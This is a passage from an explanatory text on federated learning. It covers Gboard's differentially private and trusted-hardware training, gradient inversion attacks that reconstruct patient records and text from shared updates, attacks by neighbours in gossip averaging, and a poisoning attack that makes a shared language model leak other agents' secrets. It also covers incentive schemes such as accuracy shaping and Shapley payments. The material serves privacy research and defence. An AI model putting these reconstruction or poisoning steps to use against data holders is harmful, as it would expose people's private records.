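| German | 3.2 million | 1,170 | 9.01 | −1.01% | +0.59% |
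| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 430 | 9.56 | −1.71% | +0.32% |

The last two columns compare the models with the ones they replaced, but those gains do not isolate the effect of privacy. The next-word models for American English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese give a cleaner test, because they replaced neural networks that Google had trained without differential privacy. Accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4%, and the rate at which users picked a suggestion changed by between −0.4% and +0.2%. So users would notice almost no loss from the added privacy. This is partly because Xu and colleagues first trained each model on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on the phones.

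Bandwidth was a larger burden. The British English re-ranking model had about 6.4 million parameters and trained for 1,220 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. By the same arithmetic, training would have transferred about 400 terabytes in total, and a phone that took part the maximum of five times would have sent and received about 256 megabytes.

An epsilon of 9 is a weak guarantee on paper, since it allows an observer's odds to grow up to 8,000-fold. Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives the field's rule of thumb that 10 is reasonable and 1 is strong. However, the guarantee covers everything a phone contributed over the whole training run, and it holds even against an observer who knows everybody else's data. Users in small countries get less protection because the same phones must take part more often.

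Google launched its first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, for Spanish, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). It then required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model trained on phones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that Google had replaced all the older models by July 2025.

However, the privacy guarantee held only if Google's server added the noise, and nobody outside the company could check that it did. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review listed this among the main problems left to solve.

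### Moving the training into protected hardware

Google's approach is the system from the first section, in which phones send encrypted training text to sealed hardware called a trusted execution environment. Before uploading, a phone checks that the public log lists both the key-management software and the exact training program. It then encrypts its text and attaches a policy that names that program. The key manager, which also runs in sealed hardware, releases the key only to a program that matches the policy. Keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, after which no program should be able to read the text.

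Phones no longer compute gradients at all. They send their data once, and the clipping, averaging and noise happen on the server. This has made the system faster and more private, according to the figures that Daly and colleagues published in September 2026:

| | Older system | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What phones upload | Model updates | Encrypted training text |
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
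| Privacy loss of an English model (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for the English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The zCDP figure also measures privacy loss, and smaller is again stronger. With the usual conversion and the same delta that Xu and colleagues used, one in ten billion, the two values correspond to epsilons of about 7.5 for the old system and 4.1 for the new one. An observer's odds could therefore grow at most about 60-fold under the new system, compared with 1,800-fold under the old one. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the old one and changed the suggestions about as often.

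The improvement comes from scheduling. In the older system, the server had to use whichever phones were charging, and in 5,000 rounds of English training the same phone could be used eight times. In the new system, all the uploads arrive before training begins. The English run had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds of 6,500 uploads each before any phone's data was reused, so no phone's data was used more than three times. Matching the new privacy guarantee under the old schedule would have required nearly twice as much noise.

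After a crash, the system allows a restart only from a point after the latest published model. Suppose the program publishes a noisy model after round 200 and the machine fails in round 206. If an operator could restart from round 150, the program would publish the round 200 model again with fresh noise, and anyone could average the two versions to cancel some of the noise.

The largest model that Google had trained this way by September 2026 had ten million parameters, far fewer than the large language models behind chatbots. Gboard also uses a large model to proofread whole messages, but Google does not train it directly on what people type. Xu and Zhang explain that Google trains it on synthetic data instead. Engineers prompt a large model to write conversations that sound like text messages, and then to add typical typing errors. Small models trained on real phones with differential privacy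 help to score how closely each example resembles real typing, and the proofreading model learns more from the closest matches.

Synthetic text also gives the small models a better start. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used a large model to filter public text and rewrite it in the style of phone messages. Pre-training on this text gave a relative improvement of 22.8% in next-word accuracy over pre-training on ordinary web text. Most of that advantage disappeared after the models were trained further on users' phones. Training on real typing still improved the models significantly, and Xu and Zhang call that step critical before a launch.

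### Why users take part without being paid

Google pays Gboard's users nothing for their data. In the terms of the first section, a user's utility is the benefit of a better keyboard minus the costs of taking part, and both change very little when one person joins. The average phone in the 2018 run supplied 400 of the 600 million sentences, less than a millionth, which is too few for any user to notice the effect. Google also sends the finished model to everyone, including people who contributed nothing, so users can easily free-ride. A purely self-interested user would refuse to take part if doing so had even a small cost.

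Google's engineers kept the burden on users very small. A phone joins only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi, and it stops if any of these conditions changes. A training round in 2018 took two or three minutes, which at five watts costs a few thousandths of a cent in electricity. Users don't have to label any data.

The default setting also keeps people enrolled. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, "Federated learning is turned on by default", and users can turn it off in the keyboard's privacy settings, several menus deep. If finding the switch takes half a minute and a person values their time at $15 an hour, turning it off costs them about 12 cents, thousands of times more than the electricity. Only people who value the lost privacy at more than that have a reason to turn it off. If the setting were off by default, the same reasoning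 would keep nearly everyone out.

Google also does not need any particular user. If the owners of a tenth of the 17.8 million Japanese phones had refused, still no phone would have had to take part more than twice in the 3,000 rounds. Users don't compete with each other, so nobody loses when a stranger's keyboard improves. Google pays to run the system because it wants a better product. None of this applies to the ten hospitals, which pay experts to label X-rays and may compete for patients. If one of them leaves, the others lose a tenth of the data.

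Some people are left out of training through no choice of their own. Bonawitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, and their system also excluded phones with less than two gigabytes of memory. Those users receive a model trained on other people's typing. To guard against this bias, Google tested each finished model on live users before launch, and by 2019 it had not seen a problem. Letting phones upload once, instead of computing for minutes at a time, should reduce the bias, but a phone that never gets an unmetered connection may still contribute nothing.

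### What users consent to and whom they trust

Google treats users as consenting to this training unless they object, and probably few know about it. Google asks more clearly when a person's raw data will reach its staff. For example, it collects recordings from people who dictate messages only if they agree. The recordings last up to 15 seconds, or 25 if there is silence, and human reviewers may hear them.

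According to the June 2026 version of the same help page, federated learning does not send Google the text users type. That was accurate for the older system, but the new one does send the text to Google's servers, in a form that Google's engineers should be unable to read. Whether the assurance still holds depends on how much a user trusts that protection.

| Design | What a user has to trust |
|---|---|
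| Plain updates | Google will not inspect individual updates |
| With secure aggregation | Google will not impersonate other phones, and the app does what Google says |
| With noise from the server | Google really adds the noise |
| With protected hardware | The chips are secure, and outsiders check the published programs |

The approach in the bottom row requires less trust in Google and more in AMD and Intel, which make the chips. Daly and colleagues concede that someone might still learn things by watching a sealed program from outside, for example from the timing of its work. In slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026, the team behind a related system promised that the provider would see only anonymous totals, "subject to TEE correctness", meaning as long as the sealed hardware works as intended. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written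 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) do not accept that such hardware settles the matter for private messages. A flaw in the chip can undo the hardware's guarantee, whereas end-to-end encryption relies on mathematics.

Almost no user will ever read the public log, so its value depends on researchers and journalists who might, and on Google knowing that they could. It is still an improvement on the older system, in which even an expert could inspect only the software on the phone. Google also has to trust the phones, because fake ones could feed the model bad data. The 2019 system used an Android feature that checks whether a device and its app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that this would not stop somebody with many real phones.

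## Recovering private data from shared model updates

In the simplest case, anyone who holds an agent's update can recover a record from it by division, even if the record never left the agent. Researchers long assumed that such records stayed private.

### A record recovered by division

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. Each unit of the layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and adds one more parameter, the bias:

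z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Suppose a hospital trains a one-unit model on a single patient, whose age, blood pressure and temperature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The weights are (1, −1, 2) and the bias is 0.2, so the output z is 0.2 − 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.5. The correct output y is 1 because the patient has pneumonia. The loss is ½(z − y)², and its derivative with respect to z is z − y = −0.5. The gradient entry for the bias is therefore −0.5, and the entry for each weight is −0.5 times that weight's input.

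| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient the hospital sends | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Divided by the bias entry | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |

The second row is the patient's record. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can also run the model on this record, which gives 0.5, and subtract the bias entry to get the diagnosis, 1. The division works for any loss as long as the unknown factor, here −0.5, isn't zero, because it appears in every entry and cancels.

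The calculation no longer works when the update combines two patients. If the hospital adds the gradient for a healthy patient with the record (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the entries become 0.02, −0.30, −0.22 and −0.20. Dividing the first three by the last gives (−0.1, 1.5, 1.1), which matches neither patient. Larger batches of records are generally harder to attack.

However, real layers have many units, and many networks switch a unit off whenever z is negative. A record that switches a unit off adds nothing to that unit's gradient. If only one patient's record in the batch leaves a unit on, dividing that unit's gradient entries recovers the record exactly.

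### Matching the gradient

Division rarely works directly on image models, since most of them begin with layers that reuse a few weights across the whole picture. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced a more general attack, now known as gradient inversion. The attacker needs the model's design, its parameters before the update and one agent's gradient, all of which a federated server normally has. The attack has four steps:

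1. Fill a fake image and a fake label with random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient that the model would produce on them.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the real one.
4. Adjust the fake image and label to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 2.

When the gradients match, the fake image usually looks like the real one. Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel. With a language model, they started from random words and, after 30 iterations, recovered three sentences from a conference website nearly word for word.

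The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models were untrained and Zhu and colleagues had replaced parts of the image model with smoother ones that suited the method. The attack worked only on batches of up to eight images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Even so, noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced the image model's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% without stopping the attack, and a variance of 0.01 stopped it but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. Setting more than about a fifth of the gradient's entries to zero, starting with the smallest, also stopped it, and agents can often do that without losing accuracy.

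The label is easier to recover than the image. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can always recover the label from the gradient of an ordinary classifier trained on one record. In the last layer, the gradient for each class's bias is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the class is correct, so only the correct class can have a negative value.

### Where attacks on images fail

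Later researchers reconstructed larger images, bigger batches and data from several passes of local training, but many of them used simplified models or training conditions. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether the attack works with realistic models and training conditions. They improved the standard attack, gave it the correct labels and ran it against modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They concluded that reconstruction is improbable with modern models, even from a single image. Only the smallest detector was vulnerable, and only when agents trained it with its normalisation statistics frozen.

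This result applies to a server that follows the rules and has no good examples of similar data. Valadi and colleagues note that an attacker with a model of what the images generally look like can do considerably better, and a hospital federation's server may well have public X-rays. They did not test text or tables of patient data. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so the company benefits if the risk is small.

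*CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, tested existing attacks on images and found that most of the threat lies in the first few passes of training. Defences should therefore be strongest at the start.

A server that breaks the rules is more dangerous because it chooses the parameters that agents train. It can set them so that each unit responds to very few records, which makes the division in the first example work even on large batches. *MineGrad* (2026) applies a similar idea to LoRA, which adapts a large model with less computation by having agents train only small added matrices. A server that sends out a doctored model can recover private samples from the gradients of these matrices without much computing power.

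Agents can try to detect such tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients, and Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that altered models look abnormal when inspected this way. *MAUI* (2025) describes an attack designed to evade that check. The server sends altered parameters that an anomaly detector should not flag, and it sees gradients only for the model's final layer. A hospital that trains a downloaded model without inspecting it has no protection against either kind of tampering.

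### Text from language models

Text is easier to recover than images in one respect, because an update can reveal which words an agent's text contained, as the attack on Gboard showed. The attacker then only has to work out their order. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) reports that the best attacks now recover text almost perfectly when the attacker has one agent's gradient and full knowledge of the model.

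Aggregation used to be a strong obstacle to these attacks. DAGER, one of the best, recovered batches of up to 128 sentences but failed once the number of tokens approached the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Beyond that point, almost any word could have contributed to the gradient. A small model has a width of 768, and a few agents can easily supply more tokens than that in a round.

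Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, got past this limit in November 2026. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who never sees anyone else's update:

1. The participant subtracts the new shared model from the old one and divides by the step size, which gives the average gradient. Removing its own contribution leaves the average of the others.
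2. It finds which tokens the others used and builds likely sentences from them, guided by the gradient and by the language model's sense of fluent text.
3. For each candidate sentence, it computes the gradient that training on that sentence would have produced. It accepts the sentence only if that gradient appears in the average at a consistent strength.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and searches again.

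In one test of the attack, four agents contributed 32 short sentences each. The first search recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and later searches found another 49, with no false ones. The highest recovery rate beyond the old limit was 80.2%. The rate fell to about 40% at 512 sentences and approached zero for very large aggregates. From a group of 32, the attack recovered every sentence of up to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens it found far fewer, and a third of those it accepted were wrong. The attack works best on one family of language models and is less precise on others.

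Secure aggregation would not stop this attack, because the attack needs only the sum of the updates, which the server is meant to learn and pass on. Clipping the gradients had no effect, nor did any of the 20 combinations of local step count and step size tested. Adding random noise prevented exact recovery at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

The number of agents makes a large difference to how much text an attacker can recover. A round of Google's 2018 keyboard training could have drawn on some 800,000 words, 12 times as many tokens as the largest aggregate that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. If ten hospitals each trained on 32 short notes a round, a hospital attacking the others would be working from an aggregate of only 288 notes, well within the range where the attack recovered a large share of the text.

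A participant can also tamper with the training. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) tested an attacker who was one of ten agents and trained on text crafted to make the shared model leak 100 particular secrets held by the others. The attacker extracted 83% to 100% of these secrets from each of eleven models. Having every agent make ten passes over its data before sending an update did not prevent the leak. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard reasoning tests, so the other nine agents would not have noticed a drop in quality. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that even without tampering, the finished model can repeat training text, as centrally trained models do.

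### Gossip averaging

If the server is the main danger, removing it might seem to help. In peer-to-peer learning, agents average their models with their neighbours' instead, which is called gossip averaging:

new θᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the model that agent j sends after its own training step, and for each agent i, the weights wᵢⱼ for itself and its neighbours sum to one. Suppose four hospitals are connected in a ring, and each gives equal weight to its own model and those of its two neighbours. Each model has one parameter, which is 9 for hospital A and 0 for the others.

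| Averaging step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2 | 2.33 |

The values approach 2.25, the average of all four, although A and C never communicate.

An agent with d neighbours sends and receives d models a round. With 100 agents and the 40-megabyte model from the first section, the cost per agent is:

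| Network | Models sent and received per round | Data per round |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 2 | 80 MB |
| Ring | 4 | 160 MB |
| Grid with four neighbours each | 8 | 320 MB |
| Every pair connected | 198 | 7.9 GB |

Gossip averaging relieves the server, which would otherwise move 8 gigabytes a round, but each agent communicates more than it would with a server.

### Why neighbours can see more than a server's clients

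*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) challenged the belief that gossip averaging is more private than federated learning. A participant in federated learning sees only the combined model, whereas an agent in gossip averaging receives each neighbour's model separately, and that model reflects the neighbour's own data most strongly. In a chain of five agents, the second agent's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/2, and the fifth agent's with a weight of 1/54. Pasquini and colleagues trained image classifiers on networks of 32 to 36 agents and found that a neighbour could tell whether a given image was in an agent's training set more accurately than a participant in federated learning could.

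A neighbour may also be able to isolate an agent's gradient. Suppose Hospital V has two neighbours, an attacker and Hospital U, and the attacker is also connected to U. Each model has one parameter. In one round V sends 2.1, U sends 1.8 and the attacker sends 2.1. The attacker has all three values, so it knows that V's next average is 2.00. If V then takes a training step and sends 1.95, the attacker can calculate that V's step was −0.05 and, with a step size of 0.1, that its gradient was 0.5. With that gradient, it can use any attack available to a server. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images this way from batches of 16.

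The same position lets the attacker choose V's model. Suppose V averages its own value, 1.95, with 1.75 from U and a value from the attacker. To make the average 5, the attacker sends 3 × 5 − 1.95 − 1.75 = 11.30. The attacker can therefore give V parameters designed to leak its data, as a dishonest server would. With this method the researchers recovered images from batches of 64. The attacker does not have to wait for the other models, because the previous round's models work about as well.

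These two attacks require the attacker to be connected to all of the victim's neighbours. That is less likely when agents have fewer links, but then each owner's data dominate its model. Adding links mixes the data better but also lets the attacker see more. In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) also showed that an agent can reconstruct data from agents it has no direct link to, by working backwards through the averages it receives.

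Secure aggregation among neighbours would hide the individual models, but Pasquini and colleagues argue that it matches the protection of federated learning only if every agent connects to every other. Each agent would then communicate as much as a server does. An attacker who controls two agents can also arrange for them to receive sums that differ only by the victim's model, and subtract one from the other to recover that model.

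Pasquini and colleagues concluded that peer-to-peer learning offers no privacy advantage over federated learning, but their conclusion depends on agents being free to connect to anyone. They acknowledge that agents could be secure if they can recognise trustworthy neighbours and refuse the rest. Ten hospitals that know each other are better placed to do this than strangers online.

### Adding noise across a network

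The main reply to these attacks is differential privacy designed for networks. Every agent clips its gradients and adds noise before sending anything, and the amount of noise depends on what the attacker is assumed to see:

- If all messages are public, each agent's own noise must protect it, so accuracy suffers most.
- If the attacker is a single participant, it sees only its own messages. The other agents' noise has already mixed into much of what reaches it and provides extra protection.
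- If neighbours share secret random numbers, they can add noise that partly cancels when the models are averaged, as the masks in secure aggregation do.

Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok (2023), in *Generalizing Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Multi-Agent Consensus*, measured how much accuracy is lost under the cautious approach, in which no agent relies on another's noise. They compared three methods with central training that also adds noise, so the results leave out the accuracy that central training itself loses to noise. With ten agents classifying handwritten digits at an epsilon of 1, the best method came within about 3 percentage points of central training. On a harder set of images with 100 categories, it stayed within 6 points at an epsilon of 10. It sends twice as much data per round as the other two methods, which lost more accuracy when the agents' data differed.

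Some of the lost accuracy came from overestimating the privacy loss. An agent's noise returns in later messages, so many of the messages an attacker sees contain the same noise. Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025) track these repetitions in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* and get a tighter estimate of the privacy loss for existing methods. They also designed a method that outperformed the earlier ones by having each agent coordinate its noise from one round to the next.

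Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, asked when plain gossip averaging is as private as a trusted server. They found that on a well-connected network, an agent gets nearly the same protection against a single observer as it would if a server averaged everyone's noisy updates. With 50 agents, that is like the agent adding about seven times as much noise itself. A ring network does not meet their condition for this protection against neighbours and other nearby agents, because they see an agent's model before enough noise has mixed in.

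In a test on handwritten digits with 50 agents, accuracy at an epsilon of 2 was almost the same as with a central server, even when the network had only about 15% of the possible links. At an epsilon of 0.3, the sparse network was less accurate than the central server. This weakens the objection that removing the server always reduces accuracy, but the experiment used a very simple model and gave all agents similar data. The result also assumes a fixed network and one observer who does not collude. The formal guarantee does not yet cover the kind of gradient training used in the experiment, because each agent's gradient depends on a model state that the observer doesn't see.

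### Pricing the risk before joining

An agent's privacy loss therefore depends on both what its records contain and who receives its updates. Suppose a hospital would gain $45,000 by joining a federation, the same as the gain from sharing in the first section's example, and would lose $2 million if patient records leaked. Suppose also that each party that receives the hospital's individual updates has an independent 0.5% chance of reconstructing and leaking records.

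| Who receives the hospital's updates | Chance of a leak | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| Two neighbours in a ring | 1.0% | $20,000 |
| All nine other hospitals | 4.4% | $88,000 |

The hospital would join in the first two cases and refuse in the third. Secure aggregation would lower the first figure but leave the risk from other members who attack the summed updates. Noise would lower all three but make the model less useful, which would shrink the gain from joining.

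Hospitals also have to satisfy regulators, who may judge the risk differently. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information and that another participant might be able to reconstruct it, though not easily. The project ended without an extension. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the specific risks.

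The calculation also counts only the hospital's own losses. Patients bear much of the harm when their records leak, so a hospital that expects a small fine and little publicity may join a federation that its patients would not want it to join.

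## Free-riding, and rewarding data with a better model

A hospital that accepts the privacy risk and joins a federation must still decide how many records to contribute. If every member receives the same model regardless of its contribution, each has a reason to contribute little. To remove that reason without paying anyone, *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes that the server give an agent a more accurate model the more data it contributes.

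### What one agent collects alone

In their running example, a model trained on m records has accuracy

a(m) = A − 2√(k/m)

where A is the best accuracy that any amount of data could give and k measures how hard the task is. Accuracy counts as zero wherever the formula is negative. Each record costs c to collect, so an agent working alone has a utility of a(m) − c × m. This puts money on the same scale as accuracy. If c is 0.000001, then 10,000 records cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the agent. At $2 a record, a percentage point would be worth $20,000.

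One more record raises accuracy by about √k / m^1.5, the slope of the curve. The agent collects until this gain falls to c, which happens at

m* = k^(1/3) / c^(2/3)

Accuracy is then A − 2(kc)^(1/3) and the records have cost (kc)^(1/3), which leaves a utility of A − 3(kc)^(1/3).

Suppose ten hospitals each have A = 0.95, k = 1 and c = 0.000001. Alone, each collects 10,000 records, reaches an accuracy of 93% and spends 0.01, so its utility is 0.92.

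Some tasks cost too much for any single agent. The utility formula is positive only if c is below A³/(27k), which is about 0.032 for these hospitals. The paper gives this limit as A³/(3k), or about 0.29, which contradicts its own formula. At a cost of 0.1, well below the paper's limit, an agent that followed the rule for m* would collect four or five records at a total cost of about 0.46 and get a model with an accuracy of 2%, so it would do better to collect nothing. Lone agents also collect nothing in the paper's simulations, which use a cost of 0.1 and a more exact accuracy curve. The same worked example misprints the smallest useful dataset as 4A²/k. Setting the accuracy formula to zero gives 4k/A².

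### Why free sharing adds no data

In the first section's example, ten hospitals that shared everything collected only as many records in total as one would have collected alone. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a more general version for agents with different costs. When the server trains one model on all the data and gives it to everyone, the agent with the lowest cost collects as much as it would have alone, and the others collect nothing.

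Suppose each record costs Hospital A 0.000001 to collect and costs each of nine other hospitals 0.000008. Alone, A would collect 10,000 records and the others 2,500 each, for a total of 32,500. If they share freely, everyone gets A's 10,000 records. One more record is then worth 0.000001 to any hospital, an eighth of what it would cost each of the other nine, so they stop collecting. A gets no records from them and still collects 10,000. The total falls by more than two-thirds, though the nine have a better model than they would have alone.

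The paper's main example is a law that makes self-driving car companies share their driving data. The companies would respond by collecting less, until each was training on about as much data as the company with the lowest collection costs had before the law. Free sharing doesn't help with very expensive tasks either. If a task is too expensive for even the agent with the lowest costs to attempt alone, that agent won't attempt it for the others' benefit, although ten agents could easily afford it together. The only exception is that agents with exactly equal costs can settle on splitting the work if those costs fall within a narrow range.

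### Accuracy shaping

The proposed mechanism, accuracy shaping, sets the accuracy of each agent's model according to how many records it contributes:

- Up to m* records, the agent gets a model trained only on its own data. It would have collected these records anyway, so they need no reward.
- Beyond m*, the accuracy rises by slightly more than c for each extra record. Every record is worth a little more to the agent than it costs, so the agent keeps collecting. The server uses the other agents' data to provide the extra accuracy.
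- When the promised accuracy reaches that of a model trained on everyone's data, the agent gets the full model. The server has nothing better to offer, so the agent stops.

The stopping point for ten equal hospitals is the m at which the rising line meets the accuracy of the full model:

0.93 + 0.000001 × (m − 10,000) = 0.95 − 2/√(10m)

In the solution, each hospital supplies about 26,080 records, or 260,800 in all. The table shows what one hospital would get for different contributions if the other nine each supplied 26,080.

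| Records contributed | Accuracy received | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 0.005 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 93.0% | 0.010 | 0.920 |
| 20,000 | 94.0% | 0.020 | just over 0.920 |
| 26,080 | 94.6% | 0.026 | just over 0.920 |
| 40,000 | 94.6% | 0.040 | 0.906 |

A hospital that stopped at 10,000 records would get a model that is 93% accurate, although the server could give it the 94.6% model without making anyone worse off. In equilibrium, each of the ten hospitals contributes 26,080 records and receives the full model, so the server never has to withhold anything.

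The threat works only if the server commits to the rule before anyone collects data. Once a hospital has fallen short, withholding the full model would help nobody, so a server run by the members might make an exception. Members who expected exceptions would collect less. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server always follows the published rule.

The server can weaken a model by training it on fewer records or by adding noise to its parameters. Vijayan and Low (2024), in *Self-Interested Agents in Collaborative Machine Learning*, use noise so that the server trains only one model. The server weights each agent by how well its data perform, and adds less noise to the copies of agents with larger weights. But the weights sum to one, so ten hospitals whose data perform equally well each get a weight of 0.1. In the simplest version, the server then shifts each hospital's parameters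 by a random vector of length up to 0.9. Every hospital gets a weaker model even if all share their best data, whereas accuracy shaping gives full contributors the full model.

Accuracy shaping also makes some very expensive tasks possible. At a cost of 0.1 a record, no hospital would collect anything alone, but ten hospitals under this mechanism would collect about 71 records in total and reach an accuracy of about 71%. It is also an equilibrium for every hospital to collect nothing, because the server would have no other data with which to reward the first hospital to contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

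### Who gets the gain

Every hospital ends up with a utility of 0.92, the same as it had alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens when the server knows the agents' costs. The server must leave each agent at least as well off as it would be alone, and it uses the entire gain from cooperation to get more records.

A mechanism designed for the hospitals' own benefit would collect far fewer records. Each record in the shared pool helps all ten hospitals, so collecting more is worthwhile until ten times the slope of the accuracy curve falls to the cost of collecting one record. Solving 10 / M^1.5 = 0.000001, where M is the total number of records, gives about 46,400.

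| Arrangement | Total records | Accuracy | Cost per hospital | Utility per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 100,000, never pooled | 93.0% | 0.010 | 0.920 |
| Free sharing, work split evenly | 10,000 | 93.0% | 0.001 | 0.929 |
| Accuracy shaping | 260,800 | 94.6% | 0.026 | 0.920 |
| Welfare optimum | 46,400 | 94.1% | 0.005 | 0.936 |

Accuracy shaping collects more than five times as many records as the welfare optimum, and the last 214,000 records cost the hospitals more than the hospitals gain from them. Even free-riding would leave the hospitals better off, because it gives them the same accuracy they had alone at a tenth of the cost.

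Karimireddy and colleagues aim to maximise data rather than the agents' welfare, because they expect more accurate models to benefit society in the long run. In their example, safer cars help everyone on the road. The strength of this argument depends on how much people outside the federation gain. With the ten hospitals' numbers, accuracy shaping beats free sharing if patients and other outsiders gain a little more than half as much from each point of accuracy as the hospitals do together. But 260,800 records would be the ideal number only if outsiders gained about 12 times as much as the hospitals. That might be true of a model that detects cancer, but it is less plausible for one that chooses advertisements.

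Agents still have an incentive to lower their costs. An agent with lower costs gets higher utility on its own, and so also under the mechanism, even though it must supply more records.

### Sharing the benefit by Shapley value

Payments are another way to reward data. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two payment rules that balance the budget, meaning that the total some agents pay equals the total the others receive.

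One of them, which Murhekar and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the Shapley value, an agent's average added value over all the orders in which the agents could join. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold different records. A model trained on A's records alone would be worth 6 to the three hospitals together, as would one trained on B's alone, while one trained on C's alone would be worth 3. A model trained on any two hospitals' records would be worth 8, and one trained on all three hospitals' records would be worth 9.

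| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Each hospital receives a payment equal to its Shapley value minus the benefit it gets from the model. If the full model is worth 3 to each, A and B receive 0.5 each and C pays 1. Each hospital's total benefit then equals its Shapley value, which Alkarmi and colleagues call reciprocity.

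*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) explains why people consider this division fair. The shares add up to the whole value, an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing, agents that add the same value get the same share, and an agent's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. No other rule satisfies all four conditions.

Calculating the shares takes a lot of computation because the server needs the value of a model for every possible subset of agents, which means 1,024 subsets for ten hospitals and more than a million for twenty. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) calls exact calculation intractable for more than twenty agents, and notes that the usual approximations still need thousands of evaluations. Estimates can also depend on how the server combines the updates, and a hospital whose payment changed for that reason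 would have good grounds to object. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) describes this instability as considerable, and its correction brought estimates more than a third closer to the true values in half of its tests.

The rule also leads agents to collect too much. A hospital's Shapley value averages over the orders in which hospitals could join, including those where it joins first or second, when data are scarce and another record is worth a lot. The rule therefore rewards the hospital for what each record would add to small federations that don't exist. Alkarmi and colleagues proved that under this rule, no equilibrium in which every agent contributes some but not all of its data maximises welfare.

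For the ten equal hospitals, their formula gives an equilibrium of about 15,850 records each, or 158,500 in total, which is more than three times the welfare optimum. The ten hospitals' combined benefit from the last record each one collects is only about 16% of its cost. Each hospital's utility is 0.929, about the same as with free sharing, but the model's accuracy is 94.5% instead of 93%. So the hospitals do better than under accuracy shaping, and outsiders do almost as well as they do under it.

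### Charging each agent a personal price

The other rule, the externality mechanism, adapts a 1979 proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz for paying for public goods. Each agent has a personal price for data, equal to what one more record would be worth to it at the welfare optimum. The agent pays this price for every record that the model uses, including its own, and the mechanism reimburses whatever it spent on collecting:

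*payment = cost of the agent's own records − personal price × all records used*

If some records are more useful to the agent than others, the formula counts them in proportion to their usefulness.

At the ten hospitals' optimum of 46,400 records, one more record is worth 0.0000001 to each hospital, a tenth of what it costs. If each hospital is charged that amount per record, the ten charges add up to the record's cost. If the hospitals split the work evenly, each spends 0.0046 on its own records and owes 0.0046 for the data it uses, so no money changes hands. If one hospital collects everything, it spends 0.0464 and the other nine pay it 0.0046 each, which leaves it with a net cost of 0.0046 as well.

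At these prices every hospital wants a total of 46,400 records, because another record is worth more to it than its price below that total and less above it. A hospital also cannot gain by leaving the collecting to others, since the mechanism covers the cost of any records the hospital collects.

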